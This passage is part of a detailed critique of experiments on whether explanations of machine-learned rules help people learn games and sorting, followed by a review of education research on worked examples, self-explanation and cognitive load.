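| Online, with explanations (15 people) | 8 of 24 | 2 of 37 | 0 of 29 |
| Students, examples only (4 people) | 6 of 6 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Students, with explanations (9 people) | 9 of 12 | 9 of 23 | 0 of 19 |

In 86 attempts, nobody described the three-move strategy well, not even people who had just studied an explanation of it. This is the best evidence that the rule was too difficult for them. Descriptions that covered more of the rule's conditions tended to accompany correct moves, so they partly reflect how well people played.

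The middle column makes the link between describing the rule and playing well less certain. Ai and colleagues conclude that explanations improved the written answers for wins in two moves. But online, good answers went from 1 in 33 without explanations to 2 in 37 with them, which is practically no change. Only the students showed a clear difference, and that result compares nine people with four. Yet it was the online participants whose test scores for wins in two moves rose with explanations. The people who wrote answers were not the same selection as the 58 in the main comparison, but both came from the same pool of 90. Many people seem to have played better after the explanation without being able to state the rule, or without bothering to.

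If people can use the rule for winning in two moves without being able to describe it, their failure to describe the rule for winning in three moves does not prove that they hadn't learned it. Paid online workers may also write as little as they can at the end of an hour-long experiment. A better test would be to show people several boards and ask them which ones meet the rule's conditions, because they would need to know the rule but not describe it.

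### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Ai and colleagues took their learning limits, two clauses for the online group and four for the students, from these written answers, so they explain the trial's scores with limits drawn from the same trial. This circularity casts more doubt on the size of the limit than on the prediction, because the two-move rule has two clauses and the three-move rule has seven, and any limit from two to six would have predicted the same results. The trial is compatible with such a limit but can't show where it lies. To find out, researchers would have to teach rules of three, four, five and six clauses.

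With only three kinds of position, many other accounts fit the results too. Perhaps people tried to use the two-move rule where it doesn't apply. When each player has only one mark on the board, no move can give anyone two pairs. A person who has just learned to look for two pairs would find none and might choose badly. The harm would then come from misapplying a good rule that people had learned well, and shortening the three-move rule might not prevent it.

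Some positions that take three moves to win are also more forgiving than positions that take two. In noughts and crosses, if X has the centre and O has the middle of the top row, six of the seven squares open to X still allow a forced win in three moves, so a random choice will usually be right. If the test included many positions like this, an explanation could lower scores much more than it could raise them. In the sample that wrote answers, people online chose correctly in 48% of the three-move positions they wrote about if they had explanations and 52% if they didn't, although none of them could describe a good strategy. The researchers had given priority to wrong and hesitant moves when choosing what people would write about, so these percentages can't replace the test scores, but they don't suggest a large harm.

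The main comparison also left out 32 of the 90 online participants. Ai and colleagues kept only people whose scores on the first test were within one standard deviation of the average, to exclude those who already played well and those who struggled with the interface. Because the selection used scores from before the training, it could not by itself favour one group, but it restricts the findings to middling players. The results might have differed for strong players, who might have ignored a confusing explanation, or for weak players, who might have had no better method to abandon.

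Only thirteen students at the University of Bamberg completed the experiment. After the same selection by first-test score, nine remained, of whom seven had seen explanations and two had not. Their scores varied widely and showed no significant effect in either direction. We can learn almost nothing from two people's scores about how students learn without explanations, so these results neither support nor contradict the online ones.

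Explanations had a clear effect in only one of the five samples. The three groups who played ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, and the Bamberg group was too small to give a clear result. In the remaining sample, the researchers made a separate comparison for each kind of position. A common correction for three comparisons lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.017. The benefit for wins in two moves (p = 0.028) would then no longer be significant. The harm for wins in three moves (p = 0.005) would still be significant, provided that this p-value comes from a comparison between the groups.

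Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their results are preliminary and come from a narrow domain, and that their groups differed greatly in size. In a doctoral thesis covering this line of research, *Effects of machine-learned logic theories on human comprehension in machine-human teaching*, Ai also calls the theoretical work preliminary.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. Besides the rule, the explained group saw boards that showed how the game would continue after a good move and after a bad one, while the other group saw only which move was right. People might have learned to win in two moves from the boards alone, since anyone who watches an opponent fail to block two threats can see why the move works. For wins in three moves, the sequences are longer and there is more on the screen, so the boards could have caused the confusion as well. Ai and colleagues attribute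 both effects to properties of the learned rule. To check this, they would need a third group that saw the boards without the text.

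## Why did explaining a merging rule leave scores unchanged?

According to the cognitive window, an explained rule brings no benefit if applying it takes as much work as the primitive solution. The Island Game was a weak test of this, because the rule for winning in one move is so obvious that few people would expect explaining it to help. Ai and colleagues tested the prediction again with a less obvious rule, for merging two sorted rows into one. They also wanted to know whether learning to merge makes sorting easier to learn.

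### From merging to sorting

Suppose two rows of fruit each run from lightest to heaviest. To merge them, you compare the first fruit in each row, move the lighter one to a new row, and repeat. When one row runs out, you add the rest of the other to the end of the new row. You don't need to weigh these last fruits, because they are already in order and none is lighter than the fruits you moved earlier.

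*Merge sort* uses this operation to put a jumbled row in order. In the version that the researchers chose, every item starts as a row of its own, and you merge rows in pairs until only one is left. With the numbers 4, 6, 5, 2, 3 and 1, it goes like this:

| Round | Merges | Rows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 with 6, 5 with 2, 3 with 1 | 4 6 / 2 5 / 1 3 |
| 2 | 4 6 with 2 5 | 2 4 5 6 / 1 3 |
| 3 | 2 4 5 6 with 1 3 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 |

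Each round takes three comparisons, for a total of nine. In the last round, you compare 2 with 1, 2 with 3, and 4 with 3, and then 4, 5 and 6 follow without further comparison. People who have never studied sorting often use *insertion sort* instead, which produces the same order by adding one item at a time to a sorted row. The standard version compares each new item with the sorted ones, from the largest down, and for these six numbers it would compare all 15 possible pairs.

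A modified version of Metagol, the system that produced the rules in the chemistry trial, learned merge sort. Most inductive logic programming systems choose the shortest program that fits the examples, even if it is slow to run. The modified version also minimised the number of comparisons the program made. It learned a three-line rule for merging that amounts to the instructions above, and another three-line rule that sorts by merging repeatedly.

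### The fruit-sorting trial

Ai and colleagues used pictures of fruit with hidden weights instead of numbers, because anyone can put the numbers 1 to 6 in order at a glance. Participants could compare the weights of two fruits only by entering their labels on an on-screen balance scale. A robot called Alice taught them to merge two rows, and a robot called Bob taught them to sort a single row. Participants read in a note at the start that the two tasks were connected.

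The researchers recruited 124 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to four groups. Two groups learned merging first and two learned sorting first. In each pair, one group saw explanations of merging and the other did not.

The merging lesson had six questions. In each, participants saw two sorted rows of one to four fruits and chose between two possible merged rows, which differed only in a few highlighted fruits. Everyone then found out which choice was right. The explained groups also saw the steps in pictures and text based on the machine's rule. For example, the text might say that fruit C goes before fruit B because the scale shows C is lighter. The other groups saw empty white boxes in the same places. Participants then took a test of five new merging questions, in which they had to type the whole merged row.

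In the sorting lesson, participants ordered four rows of six to ten fruits. The screen showed how many comparisons Bob had used, and the researchers encouraged people to use fewer. Many people in pilot trials had relied on insertion sort, so the researchers included rows that merge sort handles with fewer comparisons. Nobody received an explanation of sorting, because an explanation would have introduced merging too early to the groups who learned sorting first. In the final test, everyone sorted eight new rows and could still use the scale.

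Before the lessons, participants also took an eight-minute test of abstract reasoning with visual patterns. The analysis covered the 79 people who scored within one standard deviation of the average, between about 49% and 82%. Three of the groups had 20 members and the fourth had 19. Most members had a college degree, but Ai and colleagues say they had no background in programming.

The researchers scored each answer by the rank correlation between the participant's order and the correct one. A perfect order scores 1, and the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5, with only one item out of place, scores 0.657. If the correlation was negative, they dropped the minus sign and halved the result, so a perfectly reversed order scores 0.5. They reasoned that someone who reversed the order could sort but had forgotten which end to start from.

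Explanations made almost no difference to the merging scores. They had no significant effect on the sorting scores either, whichever lesson came first. People who learned merging first did better on the final sorting test than people who learned sorting first (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). The researchers' averages for different sorting strategies imply overall scores of about 0.79 for the merging-first groups and 0.70 for the sorting-first groups.

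### A rule that saved no work

Ai and colleagues had predicted that explaining the merging rule would not help. Merging needs three of the five actions they gave the machine: taking rows apart, comparing two items, and adding the remainder of a row to the end. The machine could not have learned to merge with fewer, so its rule was itself the primitive solution. Since the two have the same cognitive cost, the theory rules out a benefit from the explanation.

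In slides for a conference talk on the trial, Ai and colleagues say more simply that the explanations contained no "shortcuts" to merging. In the Island Game, by contrast, counting pairs replaces looking ahead through the opponent's replies. People have less to gain from learning to compare the first fruit in each row. They know that both rows are in order and they have a scale in front of them, so they may well make that comparison unprompted.

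In discussing the results, the researchers make a slightly weaker claim, that people's solutions after the explanations were "not sufficiently optimised" to raise their scores observably. The explanations could then have saved a little work, but too little for the trial to detect. If the two costs are equal, the explanations save no work.

The prediction also depends on which primitives the researchers supplied. Suppose they had given the machine an action for finding the lightest fruit in a collection. It could then have merged two rows using only that action, by ignoring their order and repeatedly taking the lightest fruit left. For the rows 2 4 5 6 and 1 3, a person doing this with a scale would need five comparisons to find the lightest fruit, then four, three, two and one, or 15 in total. The merging rule needs only three. The theory would then allow a benefit from explaining the merging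 rule, although neither the rule nor the participants had changed.

Whether an explanation helps therefore depends on the solution people already have, and a list of primitives can only suggest what that solution is. The researchers recorded every use of the scale in the merging test, so they could have checked whether people without explanations compared the fronts of the two rows and stopped weighing when one row ran out. If so, the explanations added nothing new. But the published strategy analysis covers only the sorting questions.

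Other research suggests that people can find good sorting methods on their own, though not reliably the best ones. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues asked 3,450 people to sort sequences of numbers they could not see and to pass their solutions on through 12 generations. Participants discovered several known sorting algorithms but rarely discovered exceptional ones. In *Children spontaneously discover efficient solutions to a difficult sorting task*, Yang, Thompson and Kidd asked children to arrange animated bunnies by height without seeing how tall they were. Their earlier conference report (2024) said that children independently found at least two efficient methods, and that older children sorted more efficiently.

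The fruit trial explained only how to merge, which is easier than sorting. If even children can work out efficient ways to sort, adults given sorted rows and a scale probably need little help to merge them. Explaining how to sort efficiently might help more, because people rarely discover the best methods.

With about 40 people on each side of the comparison, the trial could also have missed a moderate benefit and so seemed to confirm the prediction that there would be none. The result would have been more convincing if the same people had benefited from an explanation of a rule that does save work but not from the explanation of merging.

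### Why might learning to merge first help people sort?

Ai and colleagues attribute the effect of lesson order to the size of the hypothesis space. If a rule has n lines and p concepts are available for writing them, the number of possible rules grows roughly as p to the power n. The logarithm of this number, n ln p, is easier to compare.

A machine that has already learned to merge can write its sorting rule in three lines, but it has eight concepts to choose from, since merging is now one of them. Without merging, it has six concepts but needs five lines. The comparison is

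3 ln 8 < 5 ln 6

or about 6.2 against 9.0. In terms of possible rules, this is 512 against 7,776. As with the concept of a pair in the Island Game, the shorter rule more than makes up for the extra concepts.

The machine also has to learn the merging rule, which takes three lines drawn from at most seven concepts, so there are 343 possible rules. The machine can finish one search before it begins the next, so the total is only 343 + 512 = 855. The researchers conjecture that people benefit in the same way, because a smaller search is more likely to fit within working memory.

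The calculation concerns the machine's rule for merge sort, but hardly anyone in the trial used merge sort. By the researchers' own classification, the merging-first groups used it in only 20 of their 320 answers on the final test. Most of the people who did better after learning merging first must have sorted in some other way, and a smaller search for merge sort does not explain why they did better with methods that involve no merging.

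Ai and colleagues suggest that the smaller search also helped people develop *quick sort*, which, like merge sort, divides a large problem into smaller ones. In quick sort, you compare one fruit with all the others, put the lighter ones on one side and the heavier ones on the other, and then do the same within each side. Practice with merging may make quick sort easier to think of, but the calculation doesn't cover quick sort because it has no merging step.

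A simpler possibility is that the merging-first groups had practised sorting more recently. Everyone took the sorting test last, so the sorting-first groups had the merging lesson and its test between their sorting practice and the sorting test, and they may have forgotten some of what they had practised. The merging-first groups had also already used the scale before they practised sorting, which may have helped them make better use of only four practice questions.

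The researchers acknowledge that the results may reflect what people remember best from a sequence of lessons. They argue that memory cannot fully explain the results, because people in several groups changed their sorting method between practice and test. But one of the sorting-first groups changed just as visibly, so the change does not explain why the merging-first groups scored higher. A better check would replace the merging lesson with an unrelated task of the same length. If people still did better when their sorting practice came second, the advantage would not be due to merging.

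### How the researchers identified people's strategies

Scores alone cannot show whether explanations changed how people sorted. Ai and colleagues therefore looked at which fruits each person had weighed against each other, and in what order. They compared this record, or trace, with the traces of 24 computer programs. These were versions of merge sort, quick sort, insertion sort and three other methods:

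- *Bubble sort* repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order.
- *Dictionary sort* adds items to a sorted row one at a time, as insertion sort does, but finds the right place by checking the middle of the row, then the middle of the half that remains, and so on.
- A hybrid method uses insertion sort while the sorted row is short and dictionary sort once it is longer.

To count as a match, a person's trace had to share more compared pairs with the program's trace than chance would predict, and the shared pairs had to come in a similar order. In the researchers' example, a person sorting 4, 6, 5, 2, 3 and 1 made the same nine comparisons as their merge sort program. The only difference in order was that the person compared 3 with 1 before finishing the first four numbers, while the program did so afterward. The correlation between the two orders was 0.9, so the person's answer counted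 as merge sort.

The first test is a little too lenient. The slides by Ai and colleagues give 21 possible pairs for six numbers, but six of these pair a number with itself. Neither a person nor a program would make those comparisons, so these pairs always add to the apparent agreement. They don't change the result in the example, where the match is very close, but they could for a trace that only loosely resembles an algorithm.

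Ai and colleagues acknowledge that even a good match does not show that someone had an algorithm in mind. Many traces matched no algorithm, and on the final test their share of answers ranged from 20% in one group to 36% in another.

### Did explanations lead to better strategies?

For each group, the researchers picked the strategy whose share of answers had grown most between practice and the final test. They then compared answers that used this strategy with the group's other answers.

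| Group | Strategy | People who used it at least once, practice → test | Share of answers, practice → test | Average score with it | Average score of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging first, explained | Quick sort | 7 → 13 of 20 | 17.5% → 23.8% | 0.834 | 0.729 |
| Merging first, not explained | Merge sort | 2 → 9 of 20 | 2.5% → 10.0% | 0.872 | 0.827 |
| Sorting first, explained | Dictionary sort | 4 → 10 of 20 | 5.0% → 13.8% | 0.885 | 0.679 |
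| Sorting first, not explained | Insertion sort | 7 → 18 of 19 | 18.4% → 24.3% | 0.877 | 0.644 |

Ai and colleagues' main conclusion about strategy is that explanations, combined with learning merging first, led people to adopt an efficient strategy that improved their performance. They base this on the group in the top row, where the number of people using quick sort rose significantly (p = 0.031) and answers that used it scored higher than the group's other answers (p = 0.043). In the group that learned merging first without explanations, the move to merge sort was also significant (p = 0.016), but merge sort answers did not score significantly higher than the rest.

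The averages for the two merging-first groups do not support this. Quick sort answers, the explained group's best-known success, averaged 0.834. In the group without explanations, merge sort answers averaged 0.872, and all other answers averaged 0.827, about the same as the explained group's quick sort answers.

Across all answers, the merging-first group with explanations averaged about 0.75, and the one without averaged about 0.83. The sorting-first groups averaged about 0.71 with explanations and 0.70 without. The trial found no significant effect of explanations on sorting, so the 0.08 gap between the merging-first groups may be due to chance and is not evidence that the explanations did harm. But the researchers' conclusion would lead us to expect a gap in the opposite direction.

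Within the explained group, quick sort answers scored higher than the others, but quick sort itself may not be the reason. People chose how to sort, and careful people may have been more likely both to weigh the fruits systematically and to type the right order. If so, they would have scored well with another method too. The other answers also included the 25% whose traces matched no algorithm, so part of the difference may come from comparing people who had a method with people who had none.

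The bottom row of the table makes this more likely. People in that group had neither received explanations nor learned merging first. Their answers using insertion sort, a comparatively inefficient method, averaged 0.877, against 0.644 for their other answers, a much larger gap than for quick sort. Using a recognisable method was associated with good scores even when the method was slow and people had received no explanations.

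The quick sort comparison is also weaker than its p-value suggests. It compares 38 quick sort answers with 122 others. An ordinary two-sided test on the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.08, and a one-sided test gives about 0.04, so the reported figure appears to be one-sided. Both tests treat the answers as independent, although each person gave eight. Accounting for this would probably make the result even less certain.

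### Twice as many chances to use a strategy

The comparison behind the rise from 7 to 13 people has a more basic flaw. The researchers counted people as users of quick sort if at least one of their answers matched it. But the sorting practice had four questions and the final test had eight, so people had twice as many chances to be counted in the test.

Suppose each person had a 17.5% chance of using quick sort on any question, the group's average rate in practice. The chance of using it at least once would be 54% over the four practice questions and 79% over the eight test questions. In a group of 20, about 11 people would count as users in practice and 16 in the test, even if nobody changed how they sorted. That is a rise of five people, and the actual rise was six. The share of answers that used quick sort, which isn't inflated by having more questions, rose only from 17.5% to 23.8%.

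The move to merge sort was larger than the same calculation predicts. At the practice rate of 2.5%, we would expect two people in a group of 20 to use it at least once over four questions, and about four people over eight questions. The actual number rose from two to nine, and merge sort went from 2 of 80 answers to 16 of 160. This is the clearest change of strategy in the trial, and it happened in a group that saw no explanations.

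The merge sort result may still be a coincidence. Ai and colleagues say that they also analysed other strategies in each group and present the most distinctive results. Six kinds of algorithm and four groups give 24 possible comparisons, and about one of these would be expected to reach the 5% level by chance. The result would be more persuasive if the researchers had named merge sort in advance as the strategy to watch.

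Ai and colleagues suggest that the explanations made the idea of dividing a problem more concrete. They note that people who saw explanations moved towards quick sort and dictionary sort, which both divide a problem, whereas the sorting-first group without explanations moved towards insertion sort. But merge sort divides a problem too, and the people who moved towards it had seen no explanations. The explanations also showed people how to compare the first fruits in two rows, not how to split a row or check its middle.

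Later accounts of the trial claim more than its results show. In a 2025 paper, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues write that explanations supported people in rediscovering merge sort. In the group that learned merging first with explanations, 4 of 160 test answers matched merge sort, compared with 16 of 160 in the group without them. The paper also lists the trial among achievements of ultra-strong machine learning, although explanations raised neither merging nor sorting scores. In the thesis abstract, Ai similarly writes that machine explanations can lead non-experts to rediscover efficient algorithms, and that novices can develop such algorithms when concepts of increasing complexity are explained to them. But the trial does not show that the explanations were needed, because the move to merge sort came in a group that saw none.

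### A better method may not earn a better score

Explanations could have made people more efficient without affecting any of the scores. The researchers scored only the final order of the fruits, so someone who sorted six of them correctly with nine comparisons got the same mark as someone who used 15. Using fewer comparisons could raise the score only indirectly, by leaving fewer chances to misread the scale or lose track of a result.

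This measure is an odd choice for a trial about efficient sorting. The machine had learned its rule with a penalty for every comparison, and participants had been encouraged during practice to use fewer comparisons than the robot. Those who tried to do so in the test may even have lost marks by skipping a comparison they needed. The researchers recorded every comparison in the final test but do not report how many each group used. The number of comparisons behind correctly ordered answers would show more directly whether explanations had led people to better methods.

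A separate measure of efficiency would also be useful outside the laboratory. If each comparison were a medical test or a tasting by a panel of judges, a rule that gave the same answers with half as many comparisons would be worth learning, yet its explanatory effect would be zero under the scoring used here.

### Other reasons the explanations may not have helped

The merging lesson gave people little reason to study the explanations. The two choices in each question differed only in the highlighted fruits. Someone choosing between a row with B before C and a row with C before B could weigh B against C and pick the row that agreed with the scale. People could get all six questions right this way without merging anything, so they may well have paid little attention to an explanation of how to merge.

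This can't be the whole explanation, because in the merging test people had to type the complete row themselves. Someone who had answered the practice questions by checking one pair might have struggled with this, and the explanations could have helped. But merging two rows of four fruits takes at most seven comparisons, and people could keep using the scale until they were satisfied. If nearly everyone could do this, no explanation could have improved their scores much, even if it saved them a lot of work.

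Six questions may also have been too few for the explanations to take effect. The explanations covered particular comparisons, so people still had to recognise the general procedure behind them. To benefit in the sorting test, they also had to realise that they could sort a row by merging repeatedly, starting with single fruits. They were told in a note at the start to look for a connection between the tasks, but not what the connection was.

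These possibilities lead to different predictions. If people already merged efficiently, as the researchers' theory implies, their records from the merging test should show about the same number of comparisons with and without explanations. If the scores failed to capture a real improvement, the groups given explanations should have used fewer comparisons even though they scored no higher. If people ignored the explanations because the practice questions were too easy, asking them to produce the whole row during practice should make the explanations more useful.

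The groups without explanations also received a lot of help. After each practice question, they learned which of two nearly identical rows was right, and highlighting drew their attention to the fruits that differed. Six such comparisons may be enough to teach a rule as simple as merging.

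## What happens when explanations are added to worked examples?

In the fruit trial, people who studied six solved questions learned to merge about as well as people who also read explanations of the steps. Education researchers have made similar comparisons for decades, mostly in mathematics and physics. They have found that beginners usually learn more from studying worked examples than from solving the same problems themselves. Adding explanations to the examples helps only a little on average. An explanatory effect measures the benefit of adding explanations, so strong evidence that worked examples help does not show that explaining them helps.

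### Studying solutions or solving problems

*Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) reproduces a typical worked example. A box contains three red balls and two white ones. You draw two balls without putting the first one back. What is the probability that the first is red and the second white?

1. Three of the five balls are red, so the probability of drawing red first is 3/5.
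2. Four balls remain and two are white, so the probability of drawing white second is 2/4.
3. The probability of both is 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10.

In 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper found in algebra experiments that lessons pairing each practice problem with a worked example were more effective than practice alone. Many educators in the early 1980s had believed that the best way to learn to solve problems was to solve a lot of them. According to Atkinson and colleagues, students in this line of research who only practised tended to use trial and error, while those who had studied examples often chose more efficient strategies and paid more attention to the structure of a problem.

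William Carroll later found the same advantage in an ordinary algebra class, in a study reviewed in *Student Learning* (Lee and Anderson, 2013). High school students learned to turn phrases such as "five less than a number" into expressions such as x − 5. After the same introduction, one group solved 24 problems. The other group received the same 24 problems arranged in pairs, with the first problem in each pair already solved. This second group solved half as many problems but made fewer mistakes on both an immediate and a delayed test. They also finished sooner and needed less help from the teacher.

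*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 results from 55 studies of students from elementary school to university. Worked examples raised performance by 0.48 standard deviations on average, so an average student who had studied them would score higher than about 68% of students who had not. The benefit appeared when students were first learning a skill and when they were practising it. It was larger when all the examples were correct than when some or all contained mistakes.

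Worked examples sometimes save time without improving scores. *Worked examples are more efficient for learning than high-assistance instructional software* reports two experiments that compared worked examples with ordinary problems, problems with step-by-step tutoring, and examples containing errors. Students learned equally well with all four, but worked examples took much less time.

### Cognitive load theory

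Sweller explains the benefit with *cognitive load theory*, which starts from the small capacity of working memory. Suppose a beginner has to solve a(b + c) = d for b. They compare the equation with the goal, look for a step that would bring the two closer, try it, and keep track of where they are. This search can produce the right answer but leave little capacity for noticing the general pattern that would make the next problem easy. A worked example removes the search, so the beginner can study how the steps fit together.

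The theory distinguishes three kinds of load:

- **Intrinsic load** comes from the material itself. Memorising that Fe stands for iron involves very little, while multiplying out a denominator involves several elements that the learner has to consider together.
- **Extraneous load** comes from poor presentation, such as a diagram whose labels are on another page.
- **Germane load** is the effort that goes into learning the general pattern.

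Ai and colleagues' formula for cognitive cost estimates something like intrinsic load and does not include the effect of presentation. If cognitive load theory is right, people can fail to learn a rule because of its layout, even when the rule is small enough to learn.

Juhani Tuovinen and Sweller tested part of the theory with college students who were learning to use a database program. Some studied worked examples and others explored the program freely. Among students with little experience, those who explored reported more mental effort and learned less. Among experienced students, neither difference was reliable. This fits the theory, but effort ratings can't distinguish useful ("germane") effort from wasted ("extraneous") effort, so researchers can choose the label after they see how much students learned.

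Lee and Anderson contrast this theory with Koedinger and colleagues' view that examples help beginners by supplying information they lack. Adding an explanation should usually help if beginners mainly lack information. If they mainly lack capacity, an explanation could help by removing some of the work or hurt by giving them more to process.

### How much does an explanation add?

In a 2010 meta-analysis of 21 experiments, Jörg Wittwer and Alexander Renkl found that adding instructional explanations to worked examples improved learning by 0.16 standard deviations, according to Lee and Anderson. The difference was statistically significant but small. An average student who received the explanations would score higher than about 56% of students who studied the examples alone.

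A trial would need roughly 610 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. Trials as small as the Island Game and fruit trials would usually miss it.

Results varied widely around this average. Explanations helped more with conceptual knowledge, such as why a method works (an effect of 0.36), than with procedural knowledge, such as how to carry it out. The average effect was 0.22 in mathematics, but there was no clear benefit in science or in the design of teaching materials. Explanations also helped more when the comparison group was not prompted to explain the examples to themselves.

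The weaker results for procedural knowledge are discouraging because people who study a machine-learned rule are usually tested on what they can do. But a worked example already shows the steps, whereas the examples in the Island Game and chemistry trials gave only the answers, so explanations had more to add. An effect much larger than 0.16 is therefore plausible when examples omit the reasoning, as the chemistry results suggest.

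One of the more successful experiments let people choose when to read an explanation. Renkl taught student teachers to calculate probabilities from worked examples, and gave some of them a button that displayed an explanation. Those with the button did better on problems that differed in structure from the examples (*far transfer*), but not on problems much like the examples (*near transfer*). People who knew little about the subject used the button most.

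### Do people learn more by explaining to themselves?

Michelene Chi and colleagues drew attention to self-explanation in 1989 by asking students to think aloud while studying examples. Students who later solved more problems had explained more to themselves and more often noticed what they didn't understand. They had also studied longer, which could account for the result. Renkl later kept study time equal and still found differences in how students studied. The successful students either related each step to its purpose and the principle behind it, or predicted the next step and then checked. Less successful students skimmed many examples or looked at only a few.

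These studies could not show that self-explanation caused the better results, because able students may simply explain more. Experiments that prompt some students to explain avoid this problem. Bisra and colleagues combined such experiments in 2018, and Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists their results:

| Comparison | Average effect in standard deviations | Number of results |
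|---|---|---|
| Prompts while studying text | 0.79 | 14 |
| Prompts while solving problems | 0.48 | 20 |
| Prompts while studying worked examples | 0.36 | 8 |
| Prompts compared with no added explanation, all tasks | 0.67 | 41 |
| Prompts compared with an instructional explanation, all tasks | 0.35 | 6 |

The effect was smaller with worked examples than with text, perhaps because a worked example leaves fewer gaps to fill. But only eight results concern worked examples, and the type of task did not make a significant difference overall. The last row suggests that people learn more by producing an explanation than by receiving one, but Wittwer and Renkl found the two about equally effective for worked examples.

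Barbieri and colleagues, by contrast, found in their meta-analysis that worked examples had a smaller effect with self-explanation prompts than without them, and they suggest that adding prompts may not be worthwhile. This need not contradict Bisra and colleagues' result, because the two analyses compare different things. Bisra and colleagues combined experiments in which some people received prompts and others did not. Barbieri and colleagues compared studies that used prompts with other studies that didn't, and those studies may also have differed in their pupils, their topics or what the comparison group did. Comparisons within experiments are better evidence about the effect of prompts, but there is little such evidence for worked examples.

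Explaining also takes time that people could spend on something else. McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012), in *Is Self-Explanation Worth the Time?*, therefore compared self-explanation with additional practice and found modest benefits of self-explanation on only some of the measures. In Bisra and colleagues' data, the average effect was 0.72 when the people who explained spent longer than the others and 0.41 when everyone spent the same time. The difference was not significant, but it is consistent with the idea that some of the benefit may come from the extra time.

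### Explanations that repeat the example or divide attention

An explanation can reduce learning even if it is true and clear. Paul Chandler and Sweller found that people sometimes learned more from a diagram alone than from the diagram with text. Other researchers found that people learned less from hearing and reading the same words than from only hearing them. According to cognitive load theory, redundant material has this effect because people have to process it before they can tell that it adds nothing.

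Useful explanatory text can still hinder learning if readers have to search a diagram for what it refers to. Rohani Tarmizi and Sweller found this *split-attention effect* in 1988, using two theorems about circles. One group solved geometry problems in the usual way. Another group had six pairs of problems, the first in each pair already worked out, with the written solution separate from the diagram. Atkinson and colleagues report that the worked examples gave no advantage on any measure, and that students who had studied them took longer to solve the test problems. When Tarmizi and Sweller wrote the explanation into the diagram, next to the angles it described, worked examples were more effective than ordinary practice.

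Mark Ward and Sweller repeated the comparison with tenth-grade physics students learning about lenses and light. In one experiment, some students studied a conventional worked example, and others studied one with explanatory text added but not integrated into it. Students given the extra text did worse than those without it, and no better than students who had only solved problems. In the earlier formula, E was negative even though the explanation was short and correct.

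Split attention may also have contributed to the lower scores in the Island Game's three-move positions, where people had to match more text with more boards. A trial could test this by teaching the same seven-clause rule in a scattered layout and an integrated one. If scores fell only with the scattered layout, the number of clauses would not be the problem.

### Explanations that replace the learner's own thinking

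Schworm and Renkl (2002), in *Learning by Solved Example Problems*, tested explanations and self-explanation prompts together. Their 80 participants were student teachers learning to design good worked examples for geometry and physics. All of them read an introduction to the principles and then studied pairs of well and badly designed examples on a computer. Half had to answer 13 prompts by writing down why one example was better than the other. Half of those with prompts and half of those without could click on a picture of an expert teacher to hear an explanation, which made four groups of 20. Afterwards everyone chose and created examples in a test worth 34 points.

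| Group | Test score | Self-rated learning (1 to 6) | Study time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompts, no explanations | 20.4 | 3.6 | 24 |
| Explanations only | 22.8 | 4.2 | 30 |
| Prompts only | 25.8 | 4.0 | 47 |
| Prompts and explanations | 23.9 | 3.8 | 50 |

Explanations raised the average score by 2.4 points among students without prompts and lowered it by 1.9 points among students with them. Students with prompts wrote about 20 ideas without access to explanations and about 17 with it. Students who wrote more ideas also scored higher. Schworm and Renkl conclude that some students stopped working out answers when they could ask for them.

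The evidence for this is weaker than the pattern suggests. The two effects differed significantly, but neither the gain of 2.4 points nor the loss of 1.9 would be significant by itself on an ordinary t-test of the published averages. The drop in the number of ideas was significant only on a one-sided test. The prompted groups also studied for far longer, although study time was not significantly related to scores.

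Other experiments had mixed results. Lee and Anderson describe one by Robert Hausmann and Kurt VanLehn, in which students learned more from explaining examples than from putting a supplied explanation into their own words. But in an experiment on probability by Marsha Lovett, students who received explanations of worked examples did better on far transfer than students who had to explain the examples themselves. Among students who learned by solving problems, those who had to produce their own explanations did better. Lovett interpreted this to mean that learning is easier when the solution and the explanation come from the same source. When Bethany Rittle-Johnson taught children what the equals sign means in problems with numbers on both sides, direct instruction and prompts to explain both helped, and neither reduced the benefit of the other.

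The results may have differed because the prompts asked for different things. The expert's explanations in Schworm and Renkl's program more or less answered the prompts, so learners who listened to one no longer had a reason to think. Rittle-Johnson's instruction taught a procedure, but the prompts asked the children why another child's answer was right or wrong, so they still had work to do. If this is the reason, people who receive a learned rule should get questions that the rule does not answer. For example, a player who has read "make two pairs and leave your opponent with none" could try to explain why two pairs are enough.

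Explanations may also add little when people have already read about the subject. Richey (2012), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, taught middle school and university students about electricity using text, worked examples and practice problems. Some students also received conceptual explanations of the steps. These explanations harmed conceptual learning and did not improve problem solving. Wittwer and Renkl's average would lead us to expect the opposite, since explanations had helped conceptual knowledge most.

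### Feeling that one has learned

In Schworm and Renkl's experiment, the students who received only explanations rated their own learning highest but scored three points lower than the students who received only prompts. Peter Gerjets and colleagues found a similar mismatch in an experiment on probability problems. More detailed explanations increased study time and did not improve test scores, but the students who received them felt more successful.

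People may also prefer the version that teaches them less. *Erstellung beispielbasierter Lehrmaterialien* (Schworm et al., 2005) compared a program that used only self-explanation prompts with one that gave instructional explanations first and then prompts. University students learned more from the version with explanations, while students at a teacher training college learned more from prompts alone. Both groups preferred the version with explanations.

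False confidence can affect learning as well as ratings, because people who think they have understood something have no reason to keep studying it. One remedy is to show them their mistake before giving the explanation. *Are instructional explanations more effective in the context of an impasse? (2008)* describes an experiment in which some participants saw how their own understanding conflicted with the text before they read an explanation, while others read only the same explanation. Those who had seen the conflict remembered more correct information, solved more transfer problems and held fewer mistaken ideas. Feedback on a player's chosen move in the Island Game may have a similar effect, but only when the move was wrong.

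### Why the same help can hinder people who know more

Wittwer and Renkl argued in 2008 that explanations often fail because they don't fit what the learner already knows. A printed explanation is the same for every reader, so learners who lack the background cannot use it, and those who already understand the step have to read it anyway.

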